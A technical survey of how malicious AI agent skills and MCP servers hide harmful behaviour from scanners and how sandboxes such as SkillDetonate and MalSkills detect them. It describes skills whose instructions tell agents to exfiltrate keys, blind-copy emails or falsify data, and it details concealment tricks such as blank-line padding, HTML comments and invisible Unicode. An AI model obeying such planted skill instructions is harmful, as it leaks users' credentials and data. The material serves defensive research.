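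Even when a procedure for answering a question exists, it may take too long to be useful. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) demonstrated this with *opaque constants*, which are fixed values that a program computes in such a roundabout way that an analyser cannot easily determine them from the code. Calendar-export could use one to hide its second address from a scanner.

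Moser and colleagues based one kind of opaque constant on 3SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of three-part conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false". The problem is to determine whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition. With *m* variables there are 2ᵐ choices, which is more than a trillion when *m* is 40.

The program contains a formula with m true-or-false variables that no assignment of values satisfies. When it runs, it tries one random assignment, finds a condition that fails, and so always produces the same value. It checked fewer than seven conditions on average before finding one that failed. To be certain of the value without running the program, an analyser must establish that all 2ᵐ assignments fail, which amounts to solving the 3SAT problem.

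The researchers disguised three computer worms with opaque constants of this kind and a simpler kind. Four commercial scanners had recognised all three worms before they were disguised. Afterwards, two recognised none and the other two recognised two each. A research detector that looked for patterns of behaviour in the code, not fixed strings, also recognised all three before and none after. The simpler constants alone were enough to defeat the detectors of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that the difficulty of 3SAT mattered.

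That difficulty is also unproven. 3SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and it has a fast general solution only if every problem in NP does. Whether they do is the P versus NP question. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated it as publicly unsolved in late November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic analogue, long considered a warm-up for proving that no fast solution exists. The analogue concerns a different kind of computation and does not settle the question for 3SAT. Even a proof that 3SAT has no fast general solution would leave room for analysers that solve many individual formulas quickly.

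In 2007 Moser and colleagues knew of no malware that used such techniques. Simpler, related techniques have since appeared in malware. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes the password stealer StealC, which contains conditions that look variable but always have the same outcome. These conditions are far easier to resolve than a 3SAT formula, yet they helped hide part of the program from a standard analysis tool.

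A defender could treat signs of obfuscation as suspicious, but this would cause false alarms on software from companies that obfuscate their code to protect intellectual property. Moser and colleagues preferred to run the program, because most obfuscation stops working once the program computes the hidden values itself.

### How far the theorems reach

A single exception makes a statement about all programs false, so the theorems can't be used to estimate how often a scanner will fail. They also explain few of the failures in the scanner tests. SkillsMetric, for instance, missed file deletions and remote scripts for much simpler reasons.

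Pérez-Acle measured how often the difficulty arises by chance, using 2.2 million short random programs. About 1.6% of them performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30% of those that did, running it for 32 steps missed 0.2%, and running it for 128 steps or more missed none. Malware is not random, though, and its authors can deliberately delay the harm.

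No procedure can find every hidden trigger, but tools can still do well against deliberate concealment. Selçuk and colleagues report that one analyser, MineSweeper, found the trigger in every real malware sample its developers tried, taking 2 to 28 minutes for each.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no computer has. A program running on a finite machine without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In principle, an analyser could run the program until it stopped or repeated a state, but as Evans points out, the number of possible states is far too large. Even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

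A time limit helps more, because an auditor can always find out whether a program does something forbidden within its first million steps by running it for that long. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can be right about every program and always be much faster than this. Cohen's trick works here too. For any faster checker, some program runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts before time is up. Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole period was right every time, and the other seven, including one that simulated half of it, were wrong every time. A static scan that is faster than a sandbox on every tool must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no verdict.

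Defenders, however, don't have to judge every program correctly. They can accept only tools they can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. Pérez-Acle gives the example of the checker for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. A marketplace could require every exporter to list its addresses in plain text, and admit only scripts that an analyser can prove contact no others. It would then reject a calendar-export with a scrambled second address without having to unscramble the address.

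*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies the idea to agent skills with an analyser called Skillfortify. If Skillfortify reports no violations, the skill cannot exceed its declared capabilities through any kind of behaviour that the analyser models. In exchange for this guarantee, the analyser can raise false alarms, and skills that build commands or web addresses at runtime may still need dynamic analysis. The guarantee is only as strict as the declaration, so a calendar-export skill that declares broad file and network access could still steal the key.

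Strict rules exclude useful tools as well as harmful ones. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible rule, which admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation anywhere, on every possible model program of a given size. The rule admitted 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five. A more careful analyser would admit more safe programs, but if program size is unlimited, no analyser can admit all of them without also admitting harmful ones.

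Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replace the perfect verdict with a risk assessment that can be computed for a large class of program behaviours. Evans notes that a system can also block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, without predicting it. No theorem rules out a perfect system of this kind, but someone has to define the forbidden actions without also blocking useful ones.

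### What a run can prove

Dynamic analysis has these same limits when it is used to predict what a tool will do later. Cohen made this point with compilers, which translate source code into programs. A compiler can produce a new version of itself only when it receives certain source code, and Cohen's definition counts this as infection. To know which inputs would cause it, a monitor would have to recognise viruses by reading the inputs, which the first proof rules out.

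Running a program can, however, prove that it is harmful. Let B(*p*, *t*) mean that program *p* performs a forbidden action within its first *t* steps. The program is harmful if B(*p*, *t*) is true for some *t*, and safe if it is false for every *t*. One run that reaches a forbidden action proves harm, whatever the program does later. A run of a million clean steps doesn't prove safety, because the program could still perform a forbidden action at step 1,000,001. Pérez-Acle proved that no other kind of checkable evidence can establish safety for every safe program, because it would also solve the halting problem.

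If calendar-export sends the key to the second address during a sandbox run, the auditor has proof of the theft. But clean runs on each of the first 30 days of a 31-day month would not reveal a theft set for the last day. More runs under more varied conditions make an undetected theft less likely, but no finite number of runs can rule one out for every program.

The auditor's definition of harm affects what they can prove by running a script. If the rule is "The script must never send this key to an unlisted address", a single event can prove a violation. "The script's output must never depend on the key" is harder to test. An auditor could run the script twice with different keys and compare the outputs. If they differ at the same position, the output depends on the key. But if one run has produced output and the other has produced none so far, the second may only be slower. Pérez-Acle proved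 that no method can confirm every leak of this kind, even with unlimited time.

Reading a program's code can sometimes rule out behaviour that running it cannot. If a short script has no way to reach the network, an analyser can establish that it will not send the key on any date. Tools are hardest to judge when neither method works, as with a calendar-export tool that computes its second address in a form the scanner cannot resolve and contacts it only on a day when nobody is testing.

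## How behaviour stays out of a scanner's view until runtime

Malicious tools seldom use anything as elaborate as a 3SAT formula to pass a static scan. At the time of inspection, the scanner may lack a readable form of the payload, the payload itself, the conditions under which it runs, the file that contains it, or a way to predict what an agent will do with an ordinary sentence. Any one of these gaps can be enough for a tool to pass. Each needs a different remedy, and one tool can exploit several at once.

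### Encoded, fetched and triggered payloads

An encoded payload is in the folder, but in a form the scanner doesn't recognise. If calendar-export stores its second address as scrambled text, a rule that searches for web addresses finds only the documented one. Taint tracking works better here, because it can follow the private key to a network call without knowing the destination. But the code that reads and sends the key may also be scrambled. The tracker then has no data flow to follow, and the scanner finds only a block of unreadable text and a command to decode and run it.

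Malware that a skill downloads at runtime, like the ClawHavoc malware, is not in the skill's folder when a scanner reads it. Calendar-export could contain a legitimate exporter and one line that downloads an "update" on first use, and the update could steal the key. Many legitimate installers contain such a line. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called Yahoo Finance that contained almost no code. No antivirus engine flagged it, but its instructions required users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from the same publisher and judged all of them malicious.

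An analyst can follow such a link. When VirusTotal's researchers examined a malicious Polymarket skill, they queried the attacker's server and received the single line of code that gave the attacker control of the machine. But scanners often check only the package itself. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless fake skill past Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners, which do not examine the outside page that a skill links to. Following the link also shows only what the site delivers at that moment, and whoever runs the site can change it after the scan.

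A scanner may be able to read all of a triggered payload and still be unable to determine when it will run. A date trigger in calendar-export hinders a sandbox more than a scanner, since a taint tracker can follow the key to the network call whatever the date. Triggers are harder for a scanner when the condition depends on something outside the folder. Liu and colleagues found two skills that stayed dormant until a codeword arrived through Claude Code's hooks, which run an author's commands before or after the agent's actions. A scanner might find the code that checks for the codeword, but no file in the folder shows who will send it or when.

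### Skipped files and ordinary instructions

Scanners skip some files to save time and others because they have no rules for the format. If calendar-export keeps its legitimate export code in the main script and the code for the theft in a file that the scanner doesn't open, the verdict covers only the export code. Scanners can also skip part of a file. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports testing OpenClaw's own scanner with openly malicious code. The scanner truncated a long file and missed the code. A clean verdict is hard to interpret unless the scanner also lists what it read.

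In the remaining case, the scanner can read everything, but the harmful part may be a written instruction instead of code. For example, the SKILL.md of calendar-export could tell the agent to attach the user's key file to each export "so that the service can verify the account". Rules for code would miss this, so a language model would have to decide whether the instruction fits the skill's purpose.

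Two of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed worked this way. One was an email skill that told the agent to blind-copy an outside address on messages with several recipients, without asking or telling the user. The other was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. Its author had added three lines to a 484-line file, telling the agent to run a backup script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A reviewer who read only the copy would take the backup for a sensible precaution, though a comparison with the original would reveal the added lines at once.

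### What 157 malicious skills concealed

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate harmful features, which they call vulnerabilities, in their 157 confirmed malicious skills. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, 8.5% were in executable code, and the rest were in configuration and other files.

Of the 632 labels, 84% were in SKILL.md, and only 209 were for attacks on the agent through its instructions. At least 323 of the labels in SKILL.md were therefore for other types, such as commands that download and run a script. A scanner needs to search SKILL.md for dangerous commands as well as for manipulation, and one that checks only script files would miss most of both.

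The figure also depends heavily on one publisher, who made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template and accounted for 370 of the labels. Each of these skills impersonated a different brand and stated that the user's credentials would never leave the machine, but its installation command fetched and ran a script from the attacker's site. Even if all 370 labels were in SKILL.md, at least 162 of the other 262 (62%) were there too. This one campaign therefore does not fully explain the concentration in SKILL.md, although it may have raised the exact percentage.

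Two researchers compared each skill's public description with what the skill did in a sandbox. They counted a behaviour as undocumented only if both judged that a user could not have inferred it from the description. They found such behaviour in 115 skills.

| Type of undocumented behaviour | Share of all undocumented behaviours |
|---|---|
| Contact with an undisclosed network address | 47.2% |
| Conditional triggers | 18.4% |
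| Obfuscated code | 11.0% |
| Instructions in comments or markup | 6.7% |
| Other, such as silent file changes and covert logging | 16.7% |

The largest group matches the basic version of calendar-export, whose documentation omits the second address. One workflow skill, for example, sent credentials to an address that its code presented as an analytics service. Such an address needs no disguise, because it looks suspicious only to someone who compares it with the description.

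Liu and colleagues conclude that comparing documentation with behaviour is more productive than searching for code patterns. This comparison is harder before a tool runs, because a static scanner has to infer what each skill does, whereas the researchers had a record of it. Poor declarations in legitimate skills also already cause many false alarms.

Obfuscated code accounted for only 15 of the 632 labels (2.4%) and hidden instructions for another 16, compared with 159 for commands that download and run remote scripts. The 11.0% in the table is higher because it is a share of undocumented behaviours only. Most of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues collected in January 2026 did not use obfuscation, so a better decoder would have helped with few of them.

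Fifteen of the 157 skills (9.5%) contained obfuscated code, a somewhat higher share than when counting labels. If none of the 15 came from the template publisher, 21% of the other publishers' skills contained obfuscated code.

The true share may be higher still, because the researchers' method was more likely to catch openly malicious skills. They searched the whole collection for suspicious patterns and ran only the 4,287 skills that matched, so a skill disguised well enough to match no pattern went into the "likely benign" group. Among the skills they ran, they could not confirm one as malicious if its trigger condition was not met during the sandbox run.

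Liu and colleagues defined basic skills as those without undocumented behaviour and advanced skills as those with it. They also report that concealment grows with sophistication, because all of the advanced skills and none of the basic ones had undocumented behaviour, but this result follows from the definitions.

Obfuscation was rare in early 2026, but this does not show that scanners could withstand more of it. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote real malicious skills without changing their behaviour, and one widely used scanner's detection rate fell from 98.6% to 10.1%. They had tailored the rewriting to that scanner, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what a typical attacker would achieve.

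### Instructions hidden from reviewers

In October 2026, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported findings similar to those of Liu and colleagues from a larger, separate collection. Of 35,878 skills that people had submitted to the service, VirusTotal judged 6,637 malicious. About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language.

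In most of the malicious skills, a reviewer who opened the files could see the harmful instruction or code, even if its author had made it look routine. In 90 of them, or 1.4%, the author had hidden the instruction so that a person looking at the file in a browser or editor would not see what the agent reads:

| Where the instruction was | Skills |
|---|---|
| Below a long run of blank lines | 56 |
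| Inside an HTML comment | 28 |
| In invisible Unicode characters | 6 |

Some skills hid instructions below 78 to 825 blank lines, so a reviewer could easily stop scrolling before reaching them. One such skill looked up statistics from the World Health Organization. After 733 blank lines, it told the agent to report zero malaria incidence in Nigeria whatever the data showed. Other skills hid instructions in HTML comments, which don't appear when a file is displayed as a web page but are in the raw file the agent receives. In one group of skills, a comment asked the agent to send all available access keys to an outside address and described this as standard security practice.

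Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. Some authors used them to encode a whole message, and one placed them between words so that a rule that searches for a phrase such as "API keys" would miss it. The six skills contained only four distinct payloads, and some were demonstrations with harmless content.

VirusTotal calls these counts lower bounds because it included a skill only if the instruction it had flagged was itself hidden, so hidden instructions that its analysis missed are not counted. The submitted skills are not a random sample of any marketplace, so the figures do not show how common malicious skills are. But they suggest that most people who wrote malicious skills saw little need to hide their instructions, probably because few users read them.

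The three methods mainly mislead people. A scanner that reads the whole raw file also reads the hidden text, and it can treat the hiding as evidence of malice, since honest authors have little reason to put instructions for an agent after several hundred blank lines.

### Decoding, warning and refusing

A scanner can undo some concealment before it applies its rules. VirusTotal recommends removing zero-width characters, decoding or rejecting other hidden characters, and collapsing long runs of blank lines. These steps take almost no work, but the scanner should apply them to a copy because Persian text and many emoji legitimately use zero-width characters. The scanner can also decode blocks of encoded code, scan the result, and repeat if it finds another layer.

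Decoding would expose calendar-export's second address if the scanner knew the encoding. But each layer takes time to decode, and the scanner needs limits on the number of layers it unpacks and the size of the output. Decoding also fails if the script gets the key to the scrambled text from a server at runtime. No procedure can work out in advance everything that every program will produce, so every decoder will leave some encoded content unread.

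The scanner could then treat the unreadable content as a warning sign. This catches payloads that it cannot identify, but it also causes false alarms on harmless tools. When Ji and colleagues packed harmless skills so that the scanner they were testing could no longer read the contents, its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 30%. The same scanner flagged only 24% of a set of packed malicious skills. Its alarms on packed skills therefore did not help distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones, and an auditor would have had to unpack or run every one.

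A marketplace can avoid that work by refusing opaque files. OpenClaw accepts only listed file types in skills and excludes binary programs and archives, a policy Trail of Bits considers relatively strict. The rule is easy to enforce and requires no judgement about the author's intentions. It also excludes legitimate skills that depend on a compiled program, unless their authors tell users to get the program elsewhere. The scanner would not check that download, and the ClawHavoc skills delivered their malware this way. A marketplace could ban such downloads too, but it would lose skills that use the official installation commands of common developer tools. Permitted scripts can still contain encoded text, so a marketplace that restricts file types also has to check the contents of the files it accepts.

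### Reading every file

The obvious remedy for skipped files is to read every file in full and in raw form, but the work this takes depends on the size of the tool. Wang and colleagues tried to reuse the malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study and could still retrieve 57 of them. The repositories contained more than 4,000 items on average, too many to audit by hand.

A program can get through that much material, but it will raise more alarms, and a language model would be slow and costly. An auditor can have a model review a folder in pieces, but then no single review covers the whole tool. If a tool splits a theft between files, as the skill for remote-access problems does, each review might find nothing wrong.

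Calendar-export could work the same way. SKILL.md would instruct the agent to copy the key into the export folder, a configuration file would hold the second address, and the script would send the folder there. A scanner would have to connect all three to recognise the theft.

### Linking text with code

Wang and colleagues built a static scanner called MalSkills to make such connections. It works in three steps:

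1. It lists sensitive operations, such as reading a file, sending data or running a command. A set of 2,665 rules finds these in program code, and a language model looks for operations that the rules don't cover, including those described only in prose. The model has to cite the text that supports each finding and does not give a verdict at this point.
2. It joins the operations in a graph. Each operation is linked to the file it came from and to the things it acts on, such as a path or a network address. Further links show where data passes from one operation to another. A language model fills in some of the gaps, for instance by recognising that a variable called "token" and the phrase "API key" refer to the same kind of secret.
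3. It compares the graph with known malicious patterns, and a language model judges whether the connected operations amount to an attack.

For the split version of calendar-export, the graph would run from the key file to the export folder, then through the script to the second address. The theft would appear as one path, even though no single file contains all of it.

Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 malicious skills from known incidents on ClawHub and 100 popular benign ones. It caught 92% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner, using the same language model, caught 96% but wrongly flagged 23%.

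The researchers then removed one component at a time.

| Version of MalSkills | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92% | 5% |
| Without the language model that finds operations | 91% | 5% |
| Without the known malicious patterns | 92% | 5% |
| Without the language model that judges the graph | 82% | 49% |
| Without the rules that find operations | 27% | 0% |

On this test, the rules found nearly all the evidence, and the language model mainly judged it. The component meant to find operations in prose changed the result by one skill. Every version kept the graph, so the experiment doesn't show how much its links improved detection.

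The results also depend on which language model does the judging. Across the five models tested, recall ranged from 70% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 24%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, MalSkills caught more malicious skills than in the main test, but its false-positive rate was about the same as that of Cisco's scanner.

Linking files does not help when the decisive part is missing from them or when the harm never appears as a distinct operation. Most of the malicious skills that MalSkills missed were of this kind, relying on misleading documentation or sending users to an outside download. MalSkills also has rules for recognising individual operations in ten languages, but it can trace data flow only in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go.

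In a larger trial, MalSkills scanned 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces and registries and flagged 620. The researchers checked a random 100 of these and confirmed that 76 were malicious and previously unreported. If the sample is typical, about 470 of the flagged skills were malicious and about 150 were false alarms, or one for every thousand skills scanned. The rate in the benchmark was much higher, at 5%, perhaps because popular skills do more than the average skill and so give the scanner more to misjudge. The researchers checked only flagged skills, so the number of malicious skills among the other 149,488 is unknown.

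## How a sandbox watches a tool run

A tool has to decode any hidden content before it can use it, so an auditor who records calendar-export's connections learns the address it stores in scrambled form without having to decode it. The auditor can also record code that the tool downloads, because the code has to arrive before it can run.

### One run from start to verdict

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run in detail. The researchers used it to check 2,473 ClawHub skills that their static scanner had flagged.

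Each test runs in its own isolated environment, so nothing a skill changes can affect the next one. The environment has fixed limits on memory, processor use, network access and running time. It resembles a developer's computer, with a home folder, project files and settings, but contains no real data.

The auditor also plants decoy credentials, such as a fake private key in the folder where developers usually keep one. Each decoy contains a value that the auditor generates for this run alone. If that value appears in an outgoing message, the auditor knows which skill took it.

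An agent then loads the skill and carries out a task, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues word as an ordinary request that should lead to the suspected behaviour. If a skill may be stealing private keys, they ask for legitimate work on a private code repository, which gives the agent a reason to use a key. For calendar-export, a request to copy next week's events to an online calendar would work.

While the agent works, the sandbox records which functions the agent calls and with what arguments. It also records which scripts and other programs start, which files they open, which addresses they contact and, where possible, what they send. A sandbox can collect much of this from *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. To steal the key, even a disguised script normally has to make one system call to open the key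 file and another to connect to an address. Some sandboxes, including the one that Truong-Le and colleagues built, also block unsafe actions and record the attempts.

The agent produces events of its own, for example when it opens its settings or sends text to the company that runs its model. The auditor has to separate these from the skill's events. Fixed rules then compare the skill's events with the suspicion that prompted the run, and return one of three results:

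- *Confirmed*: the run reached the suspicious operation and the record contains evidence of harm, such as the decoy value in an outgoing message.
- *Refuted*: the run reached the operation under complete monitoring, and the expected harm did not follow.
- *Inconclusive*: the run never reached the operation, the agent refused, time ran out, or the monitoring was incomplete.

If calendar-export steals the key only on the last day of the month, a run on the 12th is inconclusive, because the script never reaches the code that sends the key. A system with only two verdicts might have cleared the skill. Neither the agent nor any model that helped write the task helps decide the verdict, so an author gains less by filling a skill with reassuring text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues then reviewed the static and runtime evidence by hand and confirmed 627 of the 2,473 skills as malicious.

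### Why a skill needs an agent

An analyst can usually test ordinary malware by starting the program. A skill may contain no program, only a SKILL.md file with an instruction to attach the user's key to a message. Nothing happens until an agent reads and follows that instruction.

Even a skill with a script may do nothing harmful when the script is run alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues analyse a presentation skill with a malicious backup step, like the one Liu and colleagues found. If an analyst runs the backup script without naming a file, it prints a usage message and stops. It uploads a presentation only after an agent has edited one, reached the step in SKILL.md that makes the backup mandatory, and passed the finished file to the script.

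The choice of task therefore affects what a run can reveal. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to read each skill, identify the functions and data it might touch, and write a realistic request that exercises the riskiest of them. The model also specifies which files the sandbox needs. In one example, a skill that organises files has a rule for sending certain ones off for review. The rule has no effect in an empty folder, and the danger appears only if the folder holds a file of login details that matches the rule.

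Many skills also depend on accounts or programs that a sandbox lacks. Lan and Xiao provide stand-ins, such as a fake Gmail command that records how a skill tries to use it. If a run fails early, another model diagnoses the problem, makes a change such as adding a missing file or allowing more time, and tries again within a fixed limit.

In a test on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, this system caught 44 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 benign ones. The most accurate of six static scanners caught 35 and wrongly flagged 6. A version of that scanner with a language model caught 49 but wrongly flagged 45.

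Lan and Xiao use a model to judge the record, and it can label a skill malicious even if no harm occurred. In one run, the agent inspected a skill for writing reports, found code that would send the agent's own login details to an outside server, and refused to run it. Lan and Xiao count this as a detection and record the payload as blocked. The agent found the evidence by reading the code, so some of the system's success may come from the agent's static review rather than from observed behaviour.

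### From suspicious actions to stolen data

Checking for a list of sensitive actions flags legitimate tools at runtime, just as it does in a static scan. Of the 4,287 skills that Liu and colleagues ran, 762 set off at least one runtime warning, but two researchers who reviewed all 762 confirmed only 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools for sensitive work, such as credential managers and penetration-testing utilities.

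To distinguish a credential manager from a tool that steals credentials, an auditor needs to know whether the tool sent a secret to a server and whether that server should have received it. Taint tracking can determine the first while the tool runs, as it can in source code.

Researchers used taint tracking on running programs long before agent skills existed. In *Panorama*, Yin, Song and colleagues (2007) followed sensitive information through a whole computer system to detect malware such as keyloggers and password stealers. In *TaintDroid*, Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) brought real-time tracking to Android phones and found that 20 of the 30 popular apps they monitored potentially misused private information. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 14% in the 2010 version and by 32% in a later version.

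*On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, 2008) describes the technique as robust for detecting attacks on benign software but finds serious difficulties in applying it to software that may itself be malicious. Someone writing a malicious program can design it so that the technique loses track of the data.

### How SkillDetonate works

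Ji and colleagues designed SkillDetonate to audit disguised skills. It runs each skill with an unmodified coding agent inside a container, an isolated environment that shares the core of the host's operating system. Small eBPF programs in that core record system calls. A virtual file system handles every attempt to open a file, so it controls what the skill and the agent receive.

The first difficulty is that a skill can produce new instructions during the run. A packed skill, for example, might have a harmless SKILL.md and restore its real instructions from an unreadable file on first use. If the agent never opens the restored file, the harm never happens and the run looks clean. SkillDetonate therefore treats every file that a skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. If the file has an extension typical of instructions, such as .md, SkillDetonate gives its text to the agent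 in the same session, and the agent follows it as it would the original SKILL.md. Ji and colleagues call this *closure lift*, where the closure is the original folder plus everything the skill adds to it.

The file system also replaces secrets with markers. If the skill or the agent opens a file in the skill's folder, it gets the real contents. If it opens a file on a list of sensitive files, such as a private key, it gets a marker like #data1, and SkillDetonate records which file the marker stands for. For any other file, it gets a "file not found" error.

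SkillDetonate has to follow these markers through places where they leave different traces:

- **Files and processes.** SkillDetonate uses the system calls to build a graph of which processes read and wrote which files. Once a process reads a marked file, every file it writes afterwards counts as marked. The contents make no difference, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't break the trail.
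- **Values inside one process.** A program can read a secret, encode it and send it without writing a file. SkillDetonate labels the value when the program reads it and keeps the label through the encoding.
- **The model's context.** System calls don't reveal how a language model used something it read. But the agent has seen only #data1 and never the secret. If #data1 appears in a later command or message, it must have come from the key file.

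Two policies determine the verdict. Under the *confidentiality* policy, SkillDetonate reports a skill if marked data reaches an untrusted network address. Under the *integrity* policy, the skill may write only to approved folders, such as its own, and may not install, download or run a program from an untrusted source. This policy is meant to cover attacks that steal nothing, such as installing a backdoor or destroying files. The auditor sets the lists of sensitive files, trusted addresses and approved folders.

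### Calendar-export in SkillDetonate

Suppose calendar-export has no date trigger and encodes the key before sending it. A run would go as follows:

1. The auditor puts a sample calendar in the skill's folder, because the file system would report a calendar elsewhere as missing. The auditor also lists the online calendar service as a trusted address, then asks the agent to export the events.
2. The agent reads SKILL.md and starts the script. The script opens the sample calendar and gets its real contents, which carry no marker.
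3. The script opens the private key and gets #data1. SkillDetonate records that this process now holds data from a sensitive file.
4. The script sends the events to the calendar service. SkillDetonate reports nothing, because the auditor has listed the service.
5. The script encodes #data1 and sends it to the second address. The record now links the key file to the script and the script to an address that is not on the list. This breaks the confidentiality policy, and SkillDetonate labels the skill malicious.

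In the version that splits the theft between files, SKILL.md instructs the agent to copy the key into the export folder, and the script sends the folder. The agent opens the key file, receives the marker #data1 and writes it to a new file. The marker links that file to the key even though a language model did the copying. In the version that downloads an "update", SkillDetonate's integrity policy would flag the program as coming from an untrusted source, whatever the program did. If the update consisted of new written instructions, closure lift would pass them to the agent.

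SkillDetonate can report a theft where there is none if its list of trusted addresses is incomplete. For example, a legitimate exporter may need an access key to log in to the calendar service. If it reads the key from a file on the sensitive list and sends it to a service that the auditor forgot to list, SkillDetonate reports a theft. Static scanners make a similar mistake with skills like clawcall, which send a key to the company that issued it. A person still has to decide whether a secret was allowed to go to the address SkillDetonate traced it to.

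### Results and baselines

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from the SkillJect benchmark and 622 from real marketplaces. They ran each skill in its original, obfuscated and packed forms. They also tested the benchmark skills after disguising them with VulMask, a method from other researchers. They compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with the same kind of agent that SkillDetonate uses, simply asked whether the skill was malicious.

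| Test | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark skills, original | 98.0% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| Benchmark skills, obfuscated | 96.7% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Benchmark skills, packed | 95.3% | 24% | 78.7% |
| Benchmark skills, VulMask | 89.3% | 84.7% | 38.0% |
| Real skills, original | 87.6% | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Real skills, obfuscated | 83.8% | 10.1% | 79.4% |
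| Real skills, packed | 90.5% | 9.6% | 56.6% |
| False-positive rate on benign skills | 2.0% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| Average time per skill | 153 s | 21 s | 38 s |

SkillDetonate detected an average of 96.7% of the benchmark attacks across the first three forms, and 94.8% with VulMask included. On real skills, its detection rate averaged 87.3%. The two baselines averaged 31% and 62% on the first three forms, but the paper's introduction mistakenly presents these figures as SkillDetonate's improvement over them.

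SkillDetonate's main advantage is that disguising a skill makes little difference to whether it is detected. On real skills in their original form, Cisco's scanner caught more and took a seventh of the time, so an auditor who expected no disguised skills would have little reason to prefer the sandbox on detection alone. Ji and colleagues also designed the obfuscated and packed forms to get past static scanners, so the VulMask result is a fairer test of how SkillDetonate handles unfamiliar disguises.

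The 87.3% applies only to skills that the sandbox could run. The researchers started with 703 real skills and left out 81 whose payloads they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If these count as misses, detection on the original forms falls from 87.6% to about 78%. Among the remaining 622, most of the skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a malicious instruction that the agent read but did not carry out.

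SkillDetonate raised 3 false alarms in 150 tests of benign skills, a false-positive rate of 2%. The tests used 50 benchmark skills in three forms each. At that rate and 87.3% recall, SkillDetonate would raise about 20 false alarms and 17 correct alarms in the hypothetical marketplace with 20 malicious tools among 1,000. Ji and colleagues did not measure false alarms on benign skills from real marketplaces, where more tools may send credentials for legitimate reasons.

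### What the ablations show

Ji and colleagues then removed the two main mechanisms in turn and repeated the benchmark test.

| Version | Original | Obfuscated | Packed | Average detection | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without taint tracking | 99.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without closure lift | 98.0% | 96.0% | 30.0% | 74.7% | 0.7% |

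Without taint tracking, SkillDetonate still caught almost as many malicious skills, but it raised 24 false alarms in 150 tests instead of 3. It could detect that a skill had opened a sensitive file or used the network, but not whether anything from the file had reached the network. At those rates, people checking the marketplace of 1,000 tools would have to examine about 157 false alarms instead of 20.

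Removing closure lift, by contrast, made almost no difference on original and obfuscated skills, whose instructions were available from the start. On packed skills, detection fell from 95.3% to 30% because the agent no longer received the instructions that the skill had restored. False alarms also fell, from 3 to 1.

The experiment removed all the taint tracking at once, so it doesn't show how much the markers in the model's context contributed beyond the tracking of files and processes. That would be worth knowing because older systems such as Panorama didn't have these markers.

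### Running MCP servers

An auditor can test much of an MCP server without an agent, because an ordinary program can request the server's list of functions and call them. But the auditor first has to start the server, and starting a local server means running untrusted code. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmful start-up code takes effect before any user or model calls a function. The scanner mcp-scan mainly examines function descriptions, but it has to launch the server to get them, so any harmful start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A user who runs such a scanner outside a sandbox therefore takes much of the risk that the scan is meant to prevent. In the paper's test, mcp-scan detected 4 of 120 malicious servers, all through their function descriptions.

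Many servers don't start. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tried to run 91 popular MCP-related repositories and succeeded with 35. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start or connect, and 6 failed or timed out during calls. Two-thirds of the dedicated MCP servers worked, compared with a seventh of the other repositories, which often held examples or libraries. The programming language matters too. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tried to start 7,222 local servers and succeeded with 86% of those in Python but only 12% of those in Rust.

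Once a server is running, Tan and colleagues' system chooses arguments to fit each function's declared inputs. It puts a decoy value in a text field, a decoy file's path in a file-path field, and a small number in a number field. It avoids functions whose names suggest deletion or other lasting changes. Because the decoys in files, settings and arguments all differ, the system can trace any decoy in the server's response to its source.

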